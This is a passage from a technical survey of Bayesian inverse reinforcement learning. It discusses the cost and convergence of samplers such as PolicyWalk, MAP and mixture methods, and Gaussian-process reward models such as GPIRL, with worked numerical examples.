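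The saving ends when the walk leaves the set of rewards for which π is optimal, which Choi and Kim call the reward optimality region. This region is defined by one inequality for each state and each action that π does not take there, or 432 in the same example. If a new reward breaks any of them, PolicyWalk must plan again. Even if policy iteration then needs only a round or two, each round takes time proportional to |S|³. PolicyWalk also plans before it decides whether to accept the new reward, so it may do this work for proposals that it then rejects. Smaller steps would cross fewer boundaries, but successive samples would be more alike, so each effective sample would take more steps.

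### The rapid-mixing theorem

Ramachandran and Amir also proved (Theorem 4) that under a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. The theorem requires R_max, the largest reward the prior allows, to be O(1/N).

The proof uses a lemma about random walks on a grid inside a cube that extends from −d to d in each of N dimensions. Suppose that moving a distance x, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, changes the logarithm of the density by at most Lx. Suppose also that this logarithm falls short of being concave by at most c. (A concave function has no separate peaks with a valley between them.) The walk then converges in

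O(N² d² L² e^(2c) log 1/ε)

steps. In Bayesian IRL, d is R_max. Every Q*-value lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ), and the log-likelihood in the proof adds up β times one Q*-value for each observation. Ramachandran and Amir count N observations, which gives

c = 2βN R_max / (1−γ)

and an L of order N. If R_max is proportional to 1/N, the N in c cancels and e^(2c) is a constant. The other factors are N², 1/N² and N², and their product is N².

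If R_max stays fixed as the problem grows, c is proportional to N, and the same lemma gives a bound that contains exp(4βN R_max/(1−γ)). With ten states, β = 1, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is e^400, or about 10^174. The chain may converge far sooner, since the lemma gives only an upper limit, but the theorem no longer provides a useful guarantee. Demonstrations with more than N steps further weaken the theorem, because they require an even tighter limit on the rewards. The proof also leaves out the softmax normaliser, but this doesn't affect the result, because restoring it at most doubles c and L.

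Ramachandran and Amir call the condition on R_max "not really a restriction", because the user can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards while β stays the same does change the posterior, because it makes the expert's choices look more random and the demonstrations less informative.

In the earlier example with destinations A and B, where β = 0.2, three trips to A gave the candidates (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) posterior probabilities of 0.454, 0.454, 0.002 and 0.090. If all the rewards are 100 times smaller, the expert who prefers A goes there with probability 0.5045 instead of 0.858. The same three trips then give posterior probabilities of 0.255, 0.255, 0.242 and 0.248, which are close to the prior. Multiplying the rewards by 100 afterwards restores their size but does not change these probabilities. The user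 could raise β by a factor of 100 to compensate, but c depends on the product of β and R_max, so the exponential factor would return.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021) add in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem doesn't apply when the number of states is infinite, and that its quadratic bound quickly loses its usefulness as a finite problem grows.

### Measured running times

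In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues timed three samplers on square grids of increasing size. The first was PolicyWalk, and the second, PolicyWalk-HMC, also plans but replaces PolicyWalk's random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose distant rewards that it is still likely to accept. The third, their own ValueWalk, avoids planning by sampling Q-values and calculating the rewards from them. The table gives the time per effective sample, with the time for 1,000 effective samples in brackets.

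| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s (14 min) | 0.80 s (13 min) | 0.20 s (3 min) |
| 36 | 9.00 s (2.5 h) | 4.18 s (1.2 h) | 0.71 s (12 min) |
| 144 | 246.43 s (68 h) | 18.44 s (5.1 h) | 0.77 s (13 min) |

On the smallest grid, the posterior samples from PolicyWalk and the faster ValueWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

PolicyWalk became 287 times slower when the number of states increased sixteenfold. Much of the time at 144 states was due to its small random steps, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made the sampler 13 times faster while still planning. ValueWalk was 24 times faster than that, but this second gain only roughly measures the time spent planning, because ValueWalk also moves through a different space. PolicyWalk's time rose by a factor of 27 between 36 and 144 states. If it rose by the same factor again at 576 states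 (a 24-by-24 grid), 1,000 effective samples would take 78 days.

These grids are tiny, but when the states are images or combine many continuous variables, the learner usually has to train a neural network to estimate the Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar note that training a deep Q-network, an early method of this kind, easily takes hours, and that Bayesian IRL would have to repeat the training thousands of times. At three hours per run, a chain of 10,000 steps takes 3.4 years. The million steps of PolicyWalk that Bajgar and colleagues ran on the nine-state grid would take 342 years at the same rate. Even if better hardware and algorithms cut each run to one minute, a million steps would take almost two years. Adding machines doesn't shorten a single chain, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Several chains can run in parallel, but each first has to converge to the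 posterior.

### Choi and Kim: finding one peak

In 2011, Choi and Kim avoided the computation that sampling requires by searching for the MAP estimate, which they preferred to Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean. A program can reach a peak of the posterior by following the gradient uphill.

This requires the gradient of Q* with respect to the rewards. The optimal value of a state is the largest of its values under all the fixed policies, each of which is linear in the rewards. It is therefore convex and made of flat pieces, with a well-defined gradient everywhere except at the edges where two pieces meet. Each piece corresponds to a reward optimality region. Inside a region, the gradient of Q* consists of the same weights that PolicyWalk uses for its shortcut. For the softmax likelihood, the gradient of the log posterior is

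∇ log P(R|D) = β Σ_(s,a)∈D [ ∇Q*(s,a) − Σ_b P(b|s,R) ∇Q*(s,b) ] + ∇ log P(R)

The bracket contains the gradient for the observed action minus the average gradient over all actions, weighted by the model's probability for each. In the A/B example, a learner that starts with both rewards at zero gives the expert a probability of one half of choosing A. Three trips to A give a gradient of 2.7 for r_A and −2.7 for r_B, so the first step raises r_A and lowers r_B. As the model's probability for A rises, the gradient of the log-likelihood shrinks. If the prior on each reward is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, gradient ascent stops at about 0.59 for r_A and −0.59 for r_B, where the gradients of the log-prior and log-likelihood cancel.

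Each gradient step still requires finding an optimal policy and inverting a matrix, so Choi and Kim store every policy they encounter along with its inverted matrix. After each step, the program checks whether the new reward lies in the region where a stored policy is optimal, and it plans again only if none fits. PolicyWalk stores only its current policy. Reusing stored results made the gradient method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

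Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids of 576 and 1,024 cells, divided into regions that each had one reward weight. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps. Sampling took much longer to converge than the gradient method because it needed many more iterations and had to solve an MDP in each one. The gap grew as the number of weights rose from 36 to 144. They report no sampling results for the finest divisions, which had 576 and 1,024 weights.

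They conclude that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the posterior mean, both in policy loss and in the distance between the inferred and true weights, but their results fully support this only for the Gaussian prior, which matched how they generated the rewards. With that prior, the policy loss was between 0.16 and 0.77 for the MAP estimate and between 0.50 and 2.21 for the mean. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate had the larger error in the weights in all four comparisons. It had the smaller policy loss in three of them, but in the fourth its loss was 1.63, against 0.35 for the mean.

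Even the Gaussian results don't settle which estimate is better. If the prior and likelihood are right, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean, yet the MAP weights were 3% to 5% closer to the true weights. The chains may not have converged, or the likelihood may have been a poor fit, since the simulated expert acted optimally and didn't choose by the Boltzmann formula. The experiments show that the MAP estimate gives a good policy quickly, but they don't separate the effect of the choice of estimate from the effect of sampling quality.

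A second test used a simulated car race with 3,150 states and five reward weights. The expert's weights were 1 for the goal and 0.1 for high speed. Both estimates of the speed weight were too high, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The small difference between them had a large effect. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps on average, the policy for the MAP estimate in 25 and the policy for the mean in 33. When the weight on speed is too high, the car keeps driving fast around the track instead of finishing.

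The gradient method returns a single MAP estimate instead of a posterior distribution, so it does not show which other rewards would have explained the behaviour almost as well. The log posterior may also have several peaks, in which case the starting point determines which one the method finds.

### Michini and How: states near the demonstrations

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, kept the random walk but changed which rewards it explores. They reasoned that demonstrations often cover only one part of a large state space. Changing the reward of a state far from the demonstrations hardly affects their probability, so the walk accepts almost every such change. The estimates for those states then wander, and much of the computation goes to rewards about which there is little evidence.

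Their version scores each state by its similarity to the states the expert visited:

ρ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_s′∈D exp( −‖s − s′‖² / 2σ² )

Z scales the highest score to 1, and σ sets how far the similarity reaches. To propose a change, the program picks a state at random and keeps it with probability ρ(s); otherwise it picks again. States with very low scores keep their initial reward, which is the most probable value under the prior.

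The second change is a cooling schedule, borrowed from simulated annealing, an optimisation method. Michini and How raise the ratio of posterior densities in the acceptance rule to the power 1/T and lower the "temperature" T as the walk proceeds, so that the walk becomes less and less likely to move to points of lower posterior density.

They tested both changes on a grid of 225 cells with five rooms, a reward in one room and a penalty in another. The expert chose a random action 5% of the time and gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps, all from the same starting cell. They measured error as the number of observed actions, out of 5,000, that disagreed with the best policy for the walk's current reward. The original method needed about 600 iterations to settle at roughly 500 disagreements. With cooling alone, the walk reached that level about three times faster. With both changes, it settled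 about ten times faster and at about half the error. This was a good result, since the expert's random actions alone would account for some 190 disagreements. A narrow similarity function (σ = 0.1) converged sooner than a wide one (σ = 1) but left a larger error.

Both changes reduce the number of steps, but they also make the estimate of the posterior less accurate. In the experiment, 1/T started at 25 and rose. If the posterior favours one reward over another by 5 to 1, raising that ratio to the 25th power makes it more than 10^17 to 1. The cooled walk is therefore a search for a peak, much like Choi and Kim's, and its samples greatly understate the uncertainty. Judging every method by its current reward also suits a search for a peak better than the original sampler, whose intended output is an average over many samples.

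The similarity score removes uncertainty in a different way. With σ = 0.1, a cell one step away from every demonstrated cell has a score of almost zero, so its reward never changes. The output still contains a single value for each of these cells, although the demonstrations provide the least information about them. The score also measures straight-line distance, so a cell just behind a wall counts as similar even if the expert would need many steps to reach it. Each iteration still plans for the whole grid, so the time per step stays high.

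### Several goals in one demonstration

The methods described so far explain all the demonstrations with a single reward. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) points out that a single reward can't accurately explain demonstrations from several experts, or from one expert who pursues several goals in turn. The learner could group the demonstrations and infer a reward for each group, but it usually doesn't know how many groups there are.

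Nonparametric mixtures infer the number of groups along with the rewards. They use a prior called a Dirichlet process, which statisticians often describe as a Chinese restaurant where customers (observations) arrive one at a time and sit at tables (rewards). Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with a probability proportional to a constant η. With η = 1 and nine earlier observations, six in one group and three in another, the tenth joins the first group with probability 0.6, the second with 0.3 and a new one with 0.1. The learner multiplies these probabilities by the probability of the observed action under each group's reward. If the action has a probability of 0.1 under the first reward, 0.8 under the second and 0.25 under a new one, the second group becomes the most likely, at 74%.

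Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2012, used this prior to divide a demonstration into subgoals. Each subgoal is a reward function with a positive reward in one state and zero everywhere else. They assumed that the expert reaches every subgoal, so only states in the demonstrations can be subgoals. The program can therefore plan once for each distinct demonstrated state before it starts sampling, and store the results. It then alternates between assigning each observed action to a subgoal and choosing a new subgoal for each group of actions, without planning again.

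On a grid of 400 cells with 75 observed actions, the preparation took 15.3 seconds and each iteration took 0.21 seconds. The method converged after ten iterations, for a total of 17.4 seconds. The 2007 method took 3.27 seconds per iteration and 344 seconds in total. The advantage depends on short demonstrations, because the number of planning runs grows with the number of distinct states the expert visits. Michini says he chose this example so that the total time would be close to the 16.9 seconds taken by Abbeel and Ng's method.

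In another test, the expert visited three places in turn and then returned to the start. The subgoal method found all four destinations. Three methods that assume a single reward, including the 2007 method, failed to converge because the best direction from a given cell depended on which places the expert had already visited. However, the subgoal method allows only a narrow range of rewards. A subgoal can't represent a penalty, so a detour around a dangerous area would appear as a series of attractive places along the way.

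In his thesis, Michini also reduced the computation needed for planning in two ways. The first method runs value iteration only on states near the demonstrations. It then simulates an agent that follows the resulting policy, adds any new states the agent reaches, and repeats until no new ones appear. On large grids, this was about ten times faster than planning for every state. The second method replaces planning with an existing controller, such as a helicopter's autopilot, and compares the demonstrated action with what the controller would do to reach each subgoal. In one experiment, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, through a manoeuvre. The program inferred the subgoals, and a second quadrotor flew through them. The whole process took about ten seconds on one computer. However, the accuracy of the inference depends on how closely the controller matches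 the expert, because the method treats any difference between them as evidence about the goals.

### Several experts

When the experts differ, the learner can group whole trajectories instead of single actions. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) inferred a separate reward for each task under a shared prior. They made the rewards of all the states positive and had them sum to one, which fixes the scale of the rewards and so separates it from β. But they did not try to group trajectories with similar rewards, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

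Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), used a Dirichlet process to group trajectories by reward function. Their sampler uses the gradient of the posterior to propose new rewards, so it needs fewer steps, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. Once it has learned the groups, it can reuse those results to estimate the reward behind a new trajectory efficiently. Later work extended mixtures to more flexible rewards. For example, *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers an unknown number of reward functions and represents them with neural networks.

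Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tried to speed up such a mixture by giving each processor a share of the trajectories and merging the results after every round. They used a grid of 100 cells with coloured objects and 20 trajectories from two types of expert, one attracted to red objects and the other to blue. They scored the grouping by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

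| Processors | Time for 100 rounds | Speed-up | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 s | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 s | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 s | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 s | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 s | 4.00 | 0.035 |

With eight processors the program ran almost five times faster, but the groups it found were close to random. Each processor changes its own copy of the rewards, and the merging step treats two copies as the same group only if they agree to within a millionth. Slightly different copies of one reward therefore count as separate groups, and with 16 processors the program found 16 to 18 groups instead of two. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting a single process update all the rewards and send them to the others.

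The error in the weights hardly changed with the number of processors, from which they also conclude that the rewards remained accurate, but the error was large throughout. It is the distance between the true and inferred weights after scaling both to length 1, so two unrelated (perpendicular) sets of weights are 1.41 apart. In the main experiment, a single processor grouped all the trajectories correctly after 500 rounds, yet the error was 1.355, an angle of about 85 degrees. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to everyone had a lower error of 1.194. Short steps may partly explain the large error. The program changes each weight by about 0.01 at a time, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so 500 rounds may be too few for the weights to settle.

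Dividing the trajectories among processors doesn't remove the need for planning either. The program still runs 100 sweeps of soft value iteration whenever it calculates the likelihood of a new candidate reward.

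## 2010 to 2020: Gaussian processes for unknown rewards

Most of the methods above either give every state its own reward or make the reward a weighted sum of features. With separate rewards, the demonstrations provide little information about states the expert never visited. A weighted sum carries over to new states, but it can't represent a preference that depends on how two features combine. Suppose a driver likes speed except near police cars. If speed and police presence are separate features, going faster changes the reward by the same amount whether or not police are nearby, so no choice of weights describes this driver. A Gaussian process (GP) can represent such a preference because it assumes only that states with similar features have similar rewards.

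### From similar states to similar rewards

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of states it treats the rewards as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel supplies the covariance between each pair. Levine and colleagues, who built the best-known IRL method of this kind in 2011, used the kernel

k(x,x′) = σ_f² exp( −½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k − x′_k)² )

where x_k is the value of feature k in a state. The variance σ_f² sets how far rewards typically lie from zero, and λ_k is the weight of feature k. If λ_k is zero, the feature has no effect on the reward. If it is large, two states must be close in that feature to have similar rewards. The program learns the weights from the demonstrations, so it also learns which features the expert cares about.

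Suppose someone could observe rewards directly and saw a reward of 1 in a state with x = 0. With a single feature and σ_f² = λ = 1, the GP predicts a reward of 0.61 at x = 1, with a variance of 0.63. At x = 3 it predicts 0.01, with a variance of almost 1, the prior variance. The variance therefore distinguishes a state whose reward is known to be about zero from one about which the data contain almost no information.

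In IRL the learner observes the expert's actions but not the rewards, and each action depends on the rewards in all the states the expert might reach later. The usual formulas for GP regression therefore don't apply, and the learner has to estimate the rewards and the kernel together.

### GPIRL: one objective for rewards and kernel

Levine and colleagues called their method GPIRL. Its unknowns are the kernel parameters θ and the rewards u at m chosen points in feature space, the inducing points X_u. Given u and θ, the rewards r of all the states have a Gaussian distribution with

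mean = K_ruᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u

covariance = K_rr − K_ruᵀ K_uu⁻¹ K_ru

K_uu contains the covariances among the inducing points, K_ru those between the inducing points and the states, and K_rr those among the states. To judge u and θ by the demonstrations, the learner has to average over every reward function they allow:

P(u,θ|D,X_u) ∝ P(u,θ|X_u) ∫ P(D|r) P(r|u,θ,X_u) dr

The likelihood P(D|r) is the maximum-entropy one, so evaluating it for each value of r requires a run of soft planning. The integral has no closed form, and estimating it by sampling would take one planning run per sample.

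Levine and colleagues removed the integral by setting the covariance to zero. The rewards then equal their mean with certainty, and the average becomes the likelihood of a single reward function. Up to a constant, the objective is

log P(D | r = K_ruᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u) − ½ uᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u − ½ log|K_uu| + log P(θ)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The second penalises differences in reward between states that the kernel treats as similar, and the third penalises kernels that allow very varied rewards. L-BFGS, a standard gradient method, optimises u and θ together.

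GPIRL as published therefore returns one optimised reward function and no posterior. The zero-variance approximation discards the uncertainty about the rewards given u, and the optimisation selects a single u even though many may fit the demonstrations.

A user could restore the first part after training by computing the covariance from the formula above, but it would be a poor measure of the learner's uncertainty. It is zero at every inducing point because it treats the reward there as known. If every state has an inducing point, the approximation is exact and this covariance is zero everywhere, but the demonstrations are no less ambiguous. Levine and colleagues suggested using the GP's variance to plan cautiously or to ask the expert for more demonstrations, but their experiments used only the mean.

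Other uses of GPs often keep more of the uncertainty about u, the values at the inducing points. As *Adaptive Inducing Points Selection For Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains, sparse variational inference represents u with a Gaussian, fitting its mean and covariance, instead of choosing one value. In IRL this would preserve some of the uncertainty about the inducing rewards, but it would still require repeated planning.

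### Degenerate and warped kernels

In ordinary regression the observed outputs constrain the GP, but GPIRL optimizes the outputs, which allows a degenerate solution. For two inducing points with σ_f² = 1 and a correlation of ρ between their rewards, the determinant |K_uu| is 1 − ρ². The third term of the objective therefore contributes 1.96 at ρ = 0.99 and 4.26 at ρ = 0.9999, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If u is zero at both points, the second term vanishes and the likelihood stays finite, since an expert without rewards picks actions at random. Without further safeguards, the all-zero reward would score best.

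Levine and colleagues added two. They treated the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which multiplies the covariance between two different points by exp(−σ² Σ_k λ_k). Levine and colleagues describe this noise as uncertainty about where the useful inducing points lie. They fixed 2σ² at 0.01, so two points that agree in every relevant feature have a correlation of 0.995 if the weights sum to one. This doesn't help if all the weights shrink towards zero, so they also used the prior

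log P(θ) = −½ tr(K_uu⁻²) − Σ_k log(λ_k + 1)

For the two points above, the first term subtracts about 5,000 at ρ = 0.99, far more than the 1.96 the determinant adds. The first term also stops σ_f² from shrinking to zero. The second term drives the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

The basic kernel favours rewards that change smoothly. Many tasks have rewards that are constant over wide regions and jump at a boundary, for instance three cells from an object. For these, Levine and colleagues passed each feature through an S-shaped function before comparing states:

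w_k(x_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_k − m_k)/ℓ_k))

With the centre m_k at 3 and the scale ℓ_k at 0.2, distances of 1, 2, 4 and 6 become 0.00005, 0.007, 0.993 and 1.000. The kernel then treats 1 and 2 as nearly the same distance, and likewise 4 and 6, but treats 2 and 4 as far apart. The program learns the centre and scale with the other parameters. But when the scale becomes very small, moving the centre hardly changes the objective, so the search can stop with the boundary in the wrong place. Levine and colleagues restarted the optimisation from several random points to reduce this risk.

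### What inducing points make cheaper

Each gradient step inverts K_uu, which takes time proportional to m³ for m inducing points. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, an inducing point in every state gives m = 1,024 and about 1.07 billion operations, while 100 inducing points give one million. The number of inducing points a task needs depends on how complicated the reward is. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but the learner doesn't know the regions in advance. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations as inducing points and added random states to reach the number they wanted.

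Inducing points do not reduce the computation needed for planning. At each gradient step, the program has to find the soft values of every state under the current reward and differentiate the likelihood. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) gives the derivative with respect to a state's reward as the number of times the expert visited the state minus the number of visits predicted under the current reward. Predicting those visits takes another pass through the whole MDP.

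On the 32-by-32 grid, if each of five actions can lead to five cells, one planning sweep takes roughly 25,600 multiplications, and the 66 sweeps that were enough for the corridor at γ = 0.9 take about 1.7 million. Reducing m from 1,024 to 100 cuts the combined computation for inversion and planning about 400-fold, but reducing it from 100 to 10 saves only a little more than a third, because by then planning accounts for most of the work. In a problem with millions of states, planning would take too much computation even with two inducing points.

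Inducing points have nevertheless become the usual way to apply GPs to large datasets, as Bui, Ashman and Turner note in *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (2025). But some problems need several hundred of them, according to *Input Dependent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2021). Wulfmeier and colleagues objected to GPIRL because a reward that varies a great deal across the features needs a large active set. They replaced the GP with a neural network, so the computation needed to predict a reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The network performed about as well as the best existing methods on an established benchmark and better on a new one with a highly varied reward. But it also gives one reward function, and its training algorithm solves the MDP at every step.

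### The objectworld and highway tests

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a benchmark they called objectworld, a square grid with objects at random positions, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different, random direction. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three steps of outer colour 1 and within two steps of outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractions.

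No weighted sum of the two conditions can represent this reward. The reward is negative when only the first condition holds, so the first condition's weight must be negative. The reward is zero when only the second holds, so the second condition's weight must be zero. The weighted sum would then be negative when both hold, but the true reward is positive.

The learners received the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as continuous numbers or as binary features for every possible threshold. Two colours on a 32-by-32 grid gave four continuous features or 128 binary ones. The demonstrations were eight steps long. Levine and colleagues measured the policy loss for each inferred reward, both on the original grid and on four new grids with the objects in different places. They repeated each test eight times.

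With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true reward, and these rewards carried over to the new grids. Sixteen demonstrations contain 128 steps and so cover at most an eighth of the cells. With 32 demonstrations, the results held up as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse, even with a Laplace prior that favours few non-zero weights, because it could represent only weighted sums of the features. Continuous features made this limitation harder to overcome. FIRL, an earlier nonlinear method by the same authors, builds its own features but assumes the expert is optimal, and it learned an overly complicated reward that made the expert's mistakes look intentional.

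The second benchmark was a three-lane highway. The agent could drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic, and the demonstrator drove as fast as possible but stayed below twice the traffic's speed when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With binary features, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the highway used for training, but much better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that reproduced the behaviour without depending on the right features. A second task, with a speed limit in the right-hand lane instead of near the police, gave similar results.

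These comparisons favoured GPIRL in two ways. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which a weighted sum of features represents the reward poorly, and they expected maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available. The simulated demonstrators also followed the soft policy that GPIRL's likelihood assumes. To address this, Levine and colleagues also had people drive the simulated car. GPIRL performed about as well with the human demonstrations as with the simulated ones, and again better than the other methods. None of the tests examined uncertainty, because GPIRL did not provide an estimate of it.

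### Preferences between actions

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, showed how to use Gaussian priors without planning during the search. They started with the case in which the learner knows the expert's action in every state and assumes it is optimal. The rewards must then satisfy the linear inequalities that Ng and Russell had used. Among the rewards that satisfy these inequalities, the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior is the one closest to the prior mean, where closeness depends on the prior covariance. Finding it requires solving a convex quadratic program, which standard software does efficiently.

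In the three-cell corridor, where the expert always steps right, suppose the prior mean is 1 for cell 1 and 0 for the others, with equal variances. The MAP estimate is about 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49. It lies on the boundary of the permitted region, so an expert with this reward would be indifferent between leaving cell 1 and staying. If the prior mean is zero everywhere, the estimate is also zero everywhere. Qiao and Beling write the inequalities as strict, which excludes that solution but allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. The prior mean therefore has to contain information about the task.

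Their GP model handles incomplete and inconsistent observations. It gives each action its own GP over states and records the expert's choices in a preference graph. In each observed state, the actions the expert took form the top layer and the rest form the bottom one. If there are five actions and the expert has taken two of them in that state, the graph has six edges for strict preferences, from each of the two to each of the other three, and one edge that marks the two as equally good. For a strict preference of action a over action b, the likelihood is

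Φ( (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ is a noise level. With σ = 1, an advantage of 1 in Q-value gives a probability of 0.76, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.98. For two equally good actions, the likelihood falls with the square of the difference between their Q-values. This likelihood adapts earlier work by Chu and Ghahramani on learning preferences, and researchers later fitted GP rewards to people's direct comparisons.

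Qiao and Beling avoid repeated planning by calculating Q from the observed policy instead of finding the best policy for each candidate reward. This makes Q a fixed linear function of the rewards, so finding the MAP estimate is a convex problem and any local optimum is global. The shortcut depends on the observed policy being close to optimal. If the expert made a mistake in one state, the Q-values of earlier states include its consequences, even though an expert with the candidate reward might plan to act correctly in that state. The transition matrix in the formula also covers only the observed states, so the formula omits what happens beyond them.

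In a gridworld where moves succeeded 65% of the time, Qiao and Beling compared their methods with Ng and Russell's. Given the complete policy, every method found a reward that reproduced it. When the methods were given only some trajectories, Qiao and Beling counted how often the apprentice reached the expert's goal on 1,000 new problems. The GP method succeeded more often and varied less, especially with few observations. They also simulated an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. Given the best action in half of the discretised states, the GP method produced a policy that escaped in about as many steps as one based on the true reward.

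This model does give a predictive variance for the reward of a new state, using the standard regression formula, which treats the MAP rewards as noisy measurements. The variance grows with distance from the observed states, so it helps identify unfamiliar ones. The expert's actions affect it only through the fitted kernel. Two states at the same distance from the data therefore get the same variance, even if the expert's behaviour determines one reward closely and leaves the other uncertain. Qiao and Beling didn't test whether the resulting intervals were accurate.

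### Judging a trajectory by its surroundings

Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) addresses problems where even one planning run is impractical. A robot arm with four joints, for example, has eight state variables, too many to divide into a grid. Levine and Koltun kept the maximum-entropy model and assumed deterministic motion over a fixed number of steps. Under these assumptions, the model's normaliser, Z, becomes an integral over every possible sequence of actions. Computing Z normally requires a complete policy.

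They approximated Z using only the neighbourhood of the demonstration. If g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the d action variables and H the matrix of second derivatives, both at the demonstrated actions, the log-likelihood is approximately

½ gᵀ H⁻¹ g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term penalises a reward that the expert could have increased by changing the actions slightly. The second favours rewards that fall steeply on every side of the demonstration. For a single action with a demonstrated value of 1, a reward that peaks there with a curvature of 4 scores −0.23. Moving the peak to 0 lowers the score to −2.23. Reducing the curvature to 1 then raises the score to −1.42, because a weaker preference makes the deviation less surprising.

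Computing this directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path length and of the number of action variables. If the program also treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstration, the time is only proportional to the path length. Neither method has to cover the state space.

The approximation also means that the expert's path only has to be locally optimal. For example, a driver may take every bend perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. A method that assumes global optimality has to account for the driver's preference for the long route, whereas this one compares the path only with slight variations of it. The drawback is that it ignores the choice of route even when that choice is informative.

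For rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, Levine and Koltun used the GP from GPIRL with inducing points on the demonstrated paths. In a navigation test on a plane with a reward peak surrounded by four pits, both the linear and the GP versions converged to the correct policy as the number of locally optimal demonstrations grew, while maximum-entropy IRL did not. When they replaced 25 well-chosen features of a two-joint arm with just the position of its tip, only the GP version could still learn the reward. The GP version's running time rose slowly with the number of joints, while maximum-entropy IRL on a grid was already intractable with three.

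They also used sixteen 13-second demonstrations that people recorded in a driving simulator, in aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. They then compared the learned driving with held-out human drives. The aggressive policy averaged 158.1 km/h, close to the human's 158.2. The tailgating policy averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with the human's 115.3, and stayed close behind other cars for longer. The method captured the general style better than the exact trade-off between speed and distance.

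The formula comes from a Laplace approximation. Bayesians often apply this technique to a posterior, where the curvature at the peak provides a variance. Levine and Koltun applied it to the distribution over paths under a given reward, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward. They optimised the inducing rewards and kernel parameters and used the GP's mean, so the result was again a single reward function. The method also needs features that change smoothly with the state, which makes it poorly suited to a reward that jumps at a boundary.

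### Extensions of the GP model

A GP with one kernel measures similarity in the features the user supplies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) adds further GPs between those features and the reward, with the aim of learning complicated rewards from few demonstrations. The first layers turn the supplied features into more abstract ones, and the last layer maps those to a reward, so states whose supplied features differ can still be treated as similar. Variational inference keeps a distribution over the intermediate features, which guards against overfitting. At the reward layer, though, the method uses a single value, as GPIRL does, so it doesn't directly measure how far the reward itself might be wrong. The maximum-entropy likelihood also still involves planning.

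In 2016, Lee, Choi and Oh extended GP rewards to include demonstrations of what not to do. Competent experts spend little time in bad states, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those states are. The model assigns each demonstration a proficiency, which lets the learner imitate some demonstrations and avoid the behaviour in others. This makes the data more informative, but does not by itself measure the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

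### Learning values first

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) proposed the values and calculated the reward from them, whereas the usual order is to propose a reward and then plan to find its values. They wanted to analyse how patients with spinal cord injuries moved, a problem with 80,000 states.

In their notation an agent collects a state's reward on arrival, and they define a function f(s) = r(s) + γV*(s). This is the same quantity as the optimal value of a state in the notation used for the corridor, where the agent collects the reward on departure. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

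r(s) = f(s) − γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) f(s′)

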